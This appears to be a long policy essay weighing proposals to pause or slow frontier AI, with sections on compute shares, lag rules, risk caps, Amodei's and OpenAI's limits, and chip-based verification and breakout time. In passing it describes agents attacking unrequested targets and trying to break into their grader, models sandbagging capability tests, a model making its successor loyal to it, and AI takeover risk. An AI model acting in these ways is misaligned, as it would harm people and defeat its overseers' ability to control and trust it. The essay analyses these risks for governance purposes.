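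Heninger found similar cases elsewhere. Opposition from scientists and activists has stopped much research into geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Regulators have almost ended vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. Only one researcher is known to have genetically modified human babies, and China arrested him. Heninger thinks these bans could hold because most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities, and when regulation breaks up a cluster of researchers, the cluster does not usually re-form abroad. He admits that bans do not always hold, since the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and went on developing them.

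This also weakens Barnett's projection of ever cheaper training. Algorithms have improved quickly while money and talented people poured into AI, and Heninger expects progress to slow dramatically if a long pause sent them to other industries. Heninger also thought Alexander's figure of more than 50 percent for disaster in a century without advanced AI was far too high. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, put the existential risk from engineered pandemics over the same period at about 1 in 30. Alexander was counting decline as well as extinction, so the two figures are not quite comparable.

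Heninger and Barnett disagree less than they seem to. Heninger says most of his evidence concerns global pauses of about 50 years. According to him, Barnett has accepted that ordinary regulation might hold AI back for that long, but not for a thousand years. Supporters of a halt, such as MIRI, talk about one lasting decades, and on that timescale the nuclear precedent counts against the claim that only a police state could sustain it.

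The precedent may still be a poor one. In the LessWrong discussion of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a reader pointed out that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, so politicians would give up visible benefits by restricting it. Heninger had argued that politicians could not tell AI's promises from the hype around any other technology. That argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because politicians can see what the products do and earn. If AI is much more profitable than nuclear power, or much easier to copy and hide, muddling along may not be enough to keep it paused.

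### The cost of waiting

Even a pause that worked perfectly would delay any benefits of advanced AI. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, estimates that a decade's delay would cause nearly a billion people to die of disease and old age before AI-driven medicine could save them.

The figure looks too high. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so even AI that ended death immediately would save about 600 million people in a decade, which is still 7.5 percent of the eight billion now alive. If every life counts equally and only people now alive count, a year of delay is worth it only if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least about 0.75 percentage points. That threshold is lower if medicine improves more slowly than Barnett hopes.

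Barnett's own examples are consistent with this scale. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk by ten percentage points and refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Many proposals fall between those two. The reduction needed to justify a five-year halt is less than four points, so someone who thinks the halt would reduce the risk from 20 percent to 10 percent should support it even on Barnett's terms. His case against pausing therefore depends on two further beliefs, that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and that delay would barely change the odds.

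Barnett needs another argument against people who also count future generations. In an earlier essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a delay of more than ten million years could be worth it if it cut existential risk by a single percentage point, because so many people might live later. Barnett answers that, unlike an asteroid, which would end intelligent life on Earth, AI systems that killed humanity could go on to build their own civilisation. On his view, the loss from an AI takeover would be eight billion deaths, not the whole future. This argument fails if the AI systems that replaced us had no experiences, or cared about nothing worth caring about.

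Barnett thinks delay would barely change the odds because cars, aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer through use, as people found and fixed problems. One commenter on his essay, who shared this view of how societies adapt, noted that adapting is harder when change is very fast. Another suggested speeding up specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and slowing down general-purpose models. Barnett replied that medicine also needs factories, supply chains and much else that specialised tools cannot provide, and that general AI is dangerous for the same reason that it is useful. If he is wrong and narrow tools can deliver most of the medical gains, a pause on frontier models would cause far fewer deaths from delayed treatments.

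By August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders had written to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google asking for a pause, citing models that had got out of control during tests and new viruses created with the help of AI. Londoño, arguing against a pause for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, blamed the incidents at Anthropic and Meta on testers who had accidentally left their models connected to the internet. He took the Hugging Face attack more seriously, but thought it was a reason to build better test environments. He also pointed out that the new viruses killed bacteria that had become resistant to a natural virus, so they might help treat infections that drugs no longer cure.

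He also warned that cyber defenders would lose their lead during a pause. Attackers can make up for a weaker model with more people, so defenders need the strongest models to stay ahead. This assumes that attackers would keep improving while defenders did not, which is less likely if a pause also stopped the developers whose models attackers use. His claim that a pause would stop medical breakthroughs is weaker, since scientists made these viruses with AI that already existed, and most pause proposals would leave existing models in use.

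Bostrom (2026) makes a case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which asks what would be best for people alive today and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. A person who expects to live 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,000 with it would maximise their expected years of life by accepting up to a 96 percent chance of dying at once, and Bostrom's simplest model gives a similar figure. A longer wait can become worthwhile when he allows for extra years being worth less than the first ones and for people caring more about the near future. He also argues that a foreseeable breakthrough against ageing could justify waiting much longer, perhaps 50 years, because fewer people would die in the meantime.

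These results depend on ignoring everyone not yet born. In his introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that he has left out factors that anyone would need to consider before deciding what is best overall. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström still called Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances, and mentioned that he himself was 58 and might not reach 65 if AI went wrong.

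Even so, for many settings of Bostrom's model, the best course is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). A pause at that point makes most sense if researchers learn fastest once they have the powerful system to study, which is close to what Belrose believed about feedback.

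## The case for slowing down at the right moment or on stated conditions

Some people who take the risk seriously expect a pause to help if governments and companies design it well and start it at the right stage, and to do harm otherwise. Bostrom's brief pause before full deployment is one such design. Others would have developers stop when tests find a danger sign, or slow down from a certain stage onwards. The catastrophe they mainly want to prevent is AI permanently taking control from humanity, though some also count mass harm through misuse.

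### The pause people want and the pause they might get

Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, held this kind of view in 2023. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 percent if developers built very advanced AI soon and with their approach at the time. If it had been up to him, the whole world would have paused at once. The pause would have covered general improvements to AI, better algorithms and the making of more AI chips. It would have ended when researchers knew how to take one more step with negligible risk, and a new one would have begun before the next risky step. He thought a series of such pauses might last for decades.

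He was nevertheless unsure whether to campaign for a pause, because the campaign might produce a different pause from the one he wanted. Like Belrose, he worried that researchers would move to countries that had not paused, and that progress would jump after a temporary ban on large training runs that did not restrict chips and algorithms. By then, politicians might also feel that the ban's supporters had raised a false alarm. If the rules were loose enough to rely on honesty, careful people would stop working on frontier AI while careless people continued. Governments might also restrict the release of models but not their training.

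He compared two versions of an American pause. He thought a moratorium passed by Congress would probably be good if it had broad public support and lasted until scientists could show that the risks were bounded. He thought this held even if enforcement was weak at first and other countries had not joined, because the moratorium would show the world how seriously the United States took the danger. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it and it did nothing about chips or algorithms. He called both judgements guesses.

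Belrose would count Karnofsky's good version as a partial pause and expect it to backfire. They differ mostly in their predictions about politics. Karnofsky hoped that a popular national law would spread and get stronger, while she expected it to collapse under competition. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and through her had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

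### Promising to stop if something happens

Karnofsky put more effort into responsible scaling policies. Under such a policy, a company states which dangerous capabilities it will test for and which protections each one requires. If a model has one of these capabilities and the company lacks the protection, it stops. The anonymous laboratory researcher in the September 2023 debate wanted campaigners to aim for conditional pauses of this general kind.

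Conditional pauses appeal because people who disagree about the risk can still agree on the condition. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away expects to lose little by promising to stop when it arrives, and someone who expects it next year expects the same promise to bring a pause next year. Karnofsky thought the most valuable step was getting people to accept that a pause might be necessary and that they should prepare for one. He accepted that governments might treat the companies' policies as sufficient and never regulate, but argued that regulation would be necessary anyway and should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves.

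A pause can also be conditional on what other developers do. In the example of Ines and Tom, Tom opposed a pause because he thought it had only a 20 percent chance of holding and that a failed pause would raise the risk from 20 to 25 percent. Suppose instead that developers promise to pause only once every leading developer has joined. If some refuse, nobody pauses, and the risk stays at 20 percent. Tom now expects a risk of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 18 percent, so he should support the promise. He should support it however unlikely he thinks it is that everyone will join, as long as nobody can join and then cheat in secret.

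Conditions that depend on danger signs have a different weakness. They work only if the sign appears, and someone notices it, before the harm is done. If MIRI is right that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, a company with a conditional policy would often learn that it should have stopped only after training and testing the model. That may be soon enough if the model is only slightly too dangerous and the company keeps it contained, but not if capability jumps or the model can hide its abilities. The company also has to judge its own tests when stopping would be very expensive.

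### Four ways to slow American developers

The government could control how developers use their computers without waiting for a danger sign. The most detailed designs for such controls are in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) by the AI Futures Project, a group known for its forecasts of AI progress. The group would prefer an international agreement, but it thinks American rules would be useful in the meantime and that the government could impose the simplest of them today with almost no preparation.

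**A stop.** The government would order companies to use their computing power only to serve outside customers and to leave the rest idle. Nobody could train a better model, because there would be no chips to train it on, but companies would keep earning money from existing models. The group notes that some progress could continue, because companies might generate training data and store it for later, and their engineers would still find ways to run models more cheaply. It sees the stop as a temporary measure until the government is ready for something that lets training resume.

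**Minimum shares of compute.** Companies would have to devote, for example, at least 70 percent of their computing power to outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research. A company with 100,000 chips could then use at most 5,000 of them to develop better models. Auditors with wide access to the companies would check the shares. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from elsewhere, so that they couldn't get outside firms to do part of the development for them.

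Safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research because much research is both. The group would therefore make companies publish the results of everything they do with the safety share, and nearly all the code. A company that secretly used those chips to improve its models would bear the full expense while its competitors got the benefits. However, a company that has to publish its experiments will be reluctant to run them on its best code, which may make the research less useful. The group would begin with a safety share of about 5 percent, so that little would be lost if companies misused all of it, and raise the share once the publication rules worked.

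The government would adjust the shares based on how capable the models were becoming, which it might measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines a model's results on many tests. Companies might train their models to do badly on those tests, but the group thinks auditors could catch this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and having AI systems go through the company's research records.

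Under a lag rule, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. In August 2026, their researchers would have been working with models from November 2025 or earlier. The public would usually get a new model before the company could use it for its own research, whereas a secretive developer would use it internally first. The lag would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

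The lag slows progress only a little if AI does not speed up AI research much, so people who doubt that AI will speed it up much have less reason to object. If AI does speed up research a lot, the lag slows progress when slowing matters most. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, and the group thinks they could learn to do this.

Under a cap on risk, the government would appoint several independent assessors and give them the same access as the companies' employees. Before each period, each assessor would estimate how likely a company was to cause an existential catastrophe during that period. The government would average the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and forbid any company to exceed a limit such as 1 percent a month.

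The group would start with the stop, then replace it with either the minimum shares or the lag, and move to the cap when the assessors were ready. It might skip the stop if dangerous capabilities still seemed far enough off.

### Why the group prefers the cap

The group cares about the pace of AI only as a proxy for risk. A fixed share of compute provides most of its extra time early, while models are still fairly weak. The group would rather have that time late in takeoff, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems are good enough to help with alignment and government.

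A risk cap also rewards companies for safety measures other than going slowly. If a company catches a model trying to make the next model loyal to it, the useful response is to withdraw that model until there is a good fix. A compute limit would let the company keep using the model, but under a cap the assessors' risk estimate would rise and the company would have to act. Companies would also have a reason to choose designs that people can understand, even much less efficient ones, and to put a named person in charge of withdrawing a model. They could advance faster whenever they had strong evidence that it was safe.

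The 1 percent figure comes from an example in which takeoff at full speed would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of permanent AI takeover. In the example, a cap could reduce this chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that works out at roughly 1 percent per company per month.

A monthly cap on risk does not limit the total. Three companies that each ran a separate 1 percent risk every month for 18 months would together run a risk of about 42 percent. But 18 months is the length of takeoff at full speed, and slowing down is meant to make it longer. If takeoff lasted 30 months, the same cap would allow a total of about 60 percent. To keep the total at 40 percent, the government would have to set the monthly cap a little below 0.6 percent. A monthly cap therefore has to fall as takeoff gets longer, or the cap has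 to apply to the whole period.

Even the intended result is alarming. American aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. One percent a month is about 14,000 times that rate, for an event that would end human control of the future. The group acknowledges that its limit is enormously high, and thinks companies might still find it extremely difficult to meet. Someone who shares MIRI's views could reasonably take this as an argument for a halt. The group accepts this much risk because it set the limit for a United States acting alone. It would tighten the limit if China regulated too, and relax it if China sped up.

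The group lists several ways the cap could go wrong. Competent assessors may not exist, and companies would press them for low risk estimates. A company could keep its risk low each month while neglecting research that helps only in the long run. A government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. This would be harder with compute shares, because they are the same for every company and a breach is easier to prove. A badly run cap might also displace cruder rules that companies would find harder to game.

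The choice of assessors is probably the most serious of these problems. Belrose put the total risk from a failure of alignment at 1 to 2 percent, Bengio put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent, and Yudkowsky expects almost everyone to die. All three have seen much of the same evidence, so an average of such estimates could depend more on whom the government appointed than on anything a company did. The testing organisation METR has already published a risk report on several companies, but it contains no numerical estimates. A cap would need someone to produce those numbers every month and companies to accept them.

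The group is confident that aggressive slowing should begin by about the time companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median dates for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to slow aggressively before it. They all want to start testing moderate limits immediately.

### Amodei's three steps and five principles

Two developments persuaded Dario Amodei that Anthropic and its competitors had to slow down. One was that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, which he calls recursive self-improvement. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system grading them. Amodei thought an equally misaligned group with greater abilities could do catastrophic damage, and he worried that within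 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over computers across the whole internet.

His September plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives independent evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and how it trains its models. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
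2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, although he had seen little use for extra time in 2023.

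Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for legislation with five principles, which La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* (2026) describes. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block those with unacceptable risks. Evaluators would work inside the companies. The law would limit how quickly a new model could help to build the next one. Regulators could block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels if their safeguards were not good enough for that level.

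That last principle is a conditional pause with the force of law. He rejects only a general stop when he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in the same essay. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers could not build it safely. That promise is much weaker than the legal principle, because he names no test that would change the company's mind.

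The speed limit is the most specific of the five. A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build its successors, and a qualified agency could lengthen that wait substantially. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod, which engineers lower into a nuclear reactor to slow the chain reaction (Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, 2026). The limit targets "full" self-improvement, where models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon.

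This works like the AI Futures Project's lag, but it is much shorter. Suppose a company finishes a better model every three months. With a nine-month lag, its AI research would rely on models about three generations old. With a 60-day wait, it would rely on the previous model for about two months in every three and could use its newest model for the rest. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) put the proposal into the AI Futures Project's own model of takeoff. The estimated delay is well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for, because researchers would carry on with a slightly older model.

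Another problem with the wait is that it bars a new model only from capability research, which is hard to tell from safety research. Amodei would have evaluators inside the company check, but they would have to recognise capability work even when the company described it as something else.

### OpenAI's limit relative to people

Hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei worries mostly about speed and about models that pursue the wrong aims, but Altman and Brockman think that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

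Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* (2026) quotes two proposed principles. Under the first, limits on AI would rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. Under the second, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before going past each threshold. This is a conditional pause, and it closely resembles Amodei's fifth principle. Altman expects the immediate limits to come from alignment and from whether people can monitor the models. He thinks society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it wants AI to be.

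Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* (2026) reports that OpenAI would measure the thresholds partly by perplexity, which the company considers its best approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. An agreed measure would help, and Amodei welcomed this one as a step towards it.

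Perplexity has a serious flaw as a limit, though. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that it is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay under the threshold while making a model much better at long tasks, because its perplexity would hardly change. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests, so the limit's usefulness would depend on those tests. OpenAI also calculates its perplexity figures with internal code that outsiders cannot check.

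Amodei wants a law, while Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on these standards among themselves. They do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They want the standards to be shared because OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September, which somewhat weakened its competitive position, and a company that slows down alone cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same. That is a good argument for a common rule, but an equally good one for outside enforcement.

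### Whether these steps are too small

Anthropic voluntarily adopted a shorter version of its own speed limit. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, said the offer left him nearly speechless. He supposed that six more generations of models would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

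He had made a similar complaint about the September essay. He compared the companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei wanted to slow to about 50, when the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, he thought he should have written 85 instead of 50.

His calculation is, if anything, generous to Anthropic, as he says himself, because it assumes that no progress happens during each wait. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would cause 37 days of real delay. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, his calculation gives 12 to 18 months, but their model again suggests that the real delay would be much shorter. Such a wait would still give evaluators time to examine a new model before it helped design the next one, and strengthening a law that already contained a waiting period would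 be easier than passing a new one.

Amodei had already defended the short wait in his essay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he argued even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and said Anthropic might lengthen the delay. He called it an experiment and a small first step. Häggström's stronger objection is that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait until its competitors must do so too. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever others do. People who expect less careful developers to take the lead if Anthropic falls back will find that principle harder to accept, because a delay at Anthropic might then not delay the catastrophe at all.

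Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, agreed with much of the proposed legislation, including that states should be free to go further than federal law and that companies should stay liable for the harm they cause. But he found Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate" and doubted that the first three principles would force companies to do much. A company could meet the law with a dishonest risk report, and outside testing changes little unless somebody can act on the results. He also thought companies had not given embedded evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect their trade secrets. Amodei's outline does include a power to block models, so the criticism applies most strongly to the parts that Anthropic and others have adopted voluntarily.

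Other critics objected to who would be in charge. Replying to the September essay, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and pointed out that the company asking everyone to slow down was winning the race. The November essay partly addresses his objection by calling for a law and for regulators who can overrule companies. It did not satisfy Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports.

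The disagreement with Häggström and Casar is largely about whether developers can build superintelligence safely at any speed they are likely to choose. Mowshowitz complained that Amodei asserts that they can without explaining why he believes it or how he would find out that he was wrong. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant developer took part. That condition would remove the worry about authoritarian states building superintelligence first, leaving only the benefits of AI and Amodei's confidence that it can be made safe.

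## Whether a pause can be enforced

Governments or companies that agree to pause need a way to check that the others are pausing too. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. Enforcement also requires the power to stop a party that breaks the rules. A violator could cause a catastrophe by training a model during the pause that people lose control of or that somebody uses for mass harm.

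### Why enforcement starts with chips

A developer needs chips, algorithms, data and skilled people. Chips are the easiest of these to control, because algorithms and data are information, which people can copy. Finished models are too. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top downloadable models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. (He works at MIRI and is not the Matthew Barnett who argued against a long pause.)

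Very few companies can make advanced chips, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks in production. The Dutch firm ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and it buys its mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three companies make that memory. A handful of governments could therefore count new AI chips as they leave the factory, or stop production altogether.

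Frontier training also takes a lot of chips for a long time. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw about 100 megawatts continuously, at about 10 megawatts per 10,000 chips.

Peter Barnett notes that a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. This is why MIRI wants governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model.

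### Finding the chips

New chips are the easier part of enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could follow each one from the factory to a declared data centre, because nobody today could build a frontier chip factory in secret.

Finding the chips already sold is harder. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, about ten times the number Fithian gives for Astra. An inspector who knows who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch's catalogue of individual data centres, which covers only large and visible ones, accounts for 15 percent of the chips.

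Satellites can help find large data centres because these need unusual cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has large cooling equipment for its size. One with 1,000 can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and hotels, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. One program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure of 10,000 rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But if the owner is hiding the site, they cannot rule out an undiscovered cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

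How much a hidden cluster matters depends on where the cap on training compute is set. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in little more than a day. Two other proposals set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, which would take the same cluster more than three years. The higher cap is far easier to enforce, but it permits much more capable models.

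Enforcers would depend on sales records, tax filings, informants and spies to find data centres too small for satellites to pick out. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a plan that would rely heavily on these sources, because it would register every cluster above 16 H100s. Fithian is optimistic about the paper trail, since a business that buys $10 million of computers wants the tax deduction. Smuggled chips leave no such trail. Peter Barnett adds that governments may refuse to let rivals count the chips in their military data centres.

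### Telling training from inference

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips are being used for. MIRI suggests allowing only slow cables. Inspectors could also measure the traffic between servers, which is much heavier in pre-training than when a model is answering customers.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rated how ready the technology was for each part of a halt. "High" meant that no technical obstacle remained, "medium" meant that the method still needed significant work, and "low" meant that nobody had a working prototype.

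| Task | High readiness | Medium readiness | Low readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate chips | Shipment tracking, data-centre inspections | Moving chips into declared data centres | Chips that report their own location |
| Control new chips | Shutting factories and checking that they stay shut | Inspecting working factories, controlling equipment and materials | Checking that new chips contain working controls |
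| Tell training from inference | Controls on a data centre's cables and power | Chips that can only do inference | Monitoring built into chips, monitoring software |
| Detect secret projects | Whistleblowers, espionage | Inspecting safety and security practices | Automated auditors |

All three work at MIRI, which wants a halt, and they called their ratings preliminary. The ratings cover only the technology, and no government has tried even the "High"-rated methods on a rival's AI industry.

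The methods with high ratings are mostly crude. An inspector can confirm that a building has no power, but cutting the power also ends the owner's income from inference. The methods that would let customers keep using a company's models are less mature. Inspectors might rerun a sample of the company's declared work to check that the results match, or ask for mathematical proof that a training run matched the company's description. Koopmanschap and Barten treat these as ways to avoid a shutdown, and say it is an open question whether outside measurements could cover every chip that lacks built-in security.

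Newer training methods also make training harder to distinguish from inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts it according to how well it did. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which are inference.

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, with read-only access to code, messages and records of what the chips are doing. Many companies already log all of this for their own purposes. There is a precedent, since American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. The objection is that counting warheads reveals much less than reading a laboratory's code. Choussat and Khoja reply that companies are so bad at keeping secrets that inspectors would learn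 little that spies could not.

That may be true, but companies still resist. Mowshowitz complained that they resisted evaluators they had already agreed to admit. Inspectors inside known companies would also miss a project elsewhere, so this method still depends on finding the chips.

### Responding to a violation

Koopmanschap and Barten analyze detection but do not settle how to respond to a violation. Under MIRI's draft, the response would escalate from diplomacy to sanctions and finally to force. Choussat and Khoja suggest that the United States or China could cut off the other's chip supplies or sabotage its training runs.

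A milder response is to end the pause and resume training. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) works out when the threat of resumed training would be enough to stop a country from cheating. In his example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both sides keep the pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly and isn't caught in time, and 1.0 if it is caught in time and both sides race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent.

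So monitoring can deter cheating even if it misses two violations in three. But deterrence works only on a government that sees the stakes this way. A reckless one, or one that values winning more than Gan assumes, would cheat anyway and probably succeed. The two countries Gan considers also have limited reason to pay for better monitoring. Neither would spend more on it than it gains from the pause, and on his figures, that amount would give about a 49 percent chance of catching a violation in time. A 90 percent chance would cost about three and a half times as much.

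Gan says that no evidence guides the values that the countries in his model place on survival and control, and the payoffs depend on those values. The model is useful for showing that deterring a calculating rival, which may be fairly easy, is different from being sure that nobody is cheating.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a violator would need to reach a dangerous capability, starting from whatever the pause allows. The term comes from nuclear arms control. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb, so that others would have time to react. Enforcers of an AI pause would likewise have to notice a violation and stop it before the breakout time runs out.

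A pause at a higher level of capability leaves less breakout time, because the violator has less progress left to make and can lawfully use models that are better at helping with AI research. Both effects appear in Gan's model of takeoff, which begins when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The first half of his capability scale takes about 15 months, and the second half takes three.

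Some of that acceleration comes from the growing supply of chips. If compute is held fixed to isolate the effect of capability, Gan's equations imply that a violator starting from the midpoint needs about a quarter of the time it would need from the beginning. Suppose the violator has hidden 1 percent of the research compute that the leader would have in month 15. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the violator moves at a tenth of the leader's speed. It would need about 11 years to finish if the pause began at the start of takeoff, and less than three years if the pause began at the midpoint.

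Those durations depend on Gan's assumption that AI research runs ten times as fast at the end of takeoff as at the beginning. Even if better models did not speed up research, starting from the midpoint would halve the time. An enforcer who could wait years for a whistleblower under the early pause might have only one or two chances to catch the project under the later one.

Breakout time, which is how long a rival would need to overtake the leader by secretly resuming work, also shrinks during a pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months even though nobody is training frontier models with it. A rival six months behind the frozen leader would then need 12 months to overtake it at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year, and 5.7 months after two. Faster cheating takes more monitoring to deter, and in his model the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain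 from the pause from month 19 onward. Halving the cost of monitoring would move that date to about month 32, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the first day.

A government can lengthen breakout time by pausing earlier, limiting the number of chips capable of training, or keeping stronger models out of use. The last is hard once those models exist. Peter Barnett argues that the owner of a dangerous model may be unable to prove to other countries that it has deleted every copy, and he classes developing such a model as almost impossible to reverse.

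### How a cap on compute loses force

Better algorithms also shorten breakout time, even if no one buys more chips. Suppose a law caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After two years, a run at the cap can produce a model that would have needed 9 times as much compute when the cap took effect. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the model would have needed 36 times as much.

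Peter Barnett collects estimates of the real rate that range from threefold to 60-fold a year. The highest is MIRI's figure for developers who are catching up. A violator trying to reproduce a known model might benefit from something like the higher rate. One trying to go beyond anything yet built would probably get the lower rate, and that case is more relevant to the kind of catastrophe a pause is meant to prevent.

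The last column of this table shows how long it would be before a cap of 10^24 FLOP allowed models as capable as those a cap of 10^27 FLOP (a thousand times higher) allows today. The first row uses a hypothetical rate for a world in which governments restrict research.

| Improvement in methods per year | What the cap admits after 2 years, in old compute | Time until it admits 1,000 times as much |
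|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.25 times the cap | 17 years |
| 3-fold | 9 times | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 36 times | 3.9 years |
| 60-fold | 3,600 times | 1.7 years |

As methods improve, smaller clusters become dangerous. Governments can lower the cap in response, but inspectors then have to find those clusters as well. Peter Barnett expects the approach to become infeasible at some point if progress continues, for example when one consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

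He also thinks that any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research. A pause would slow research somewhat even without them, because it would stop the largest training runs that developers use to test new methods. Nobody has a good estimate of how much further the limits in MIRI's draft would slow it, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question for later work. The 1.5-fold rate in the table could easily be too optimistic.

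Checking limits on research is harder than checking limits on training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that would read people's prompts to AI models and the models' answers to catch forbidden work, but notes that this would cover only monitored chips. Since inference needs few chips, enforcers would have to monitor virtually all the relevant clusters to have much confidence. Tracking human researchers does little good if AI systems can do the research themselves.

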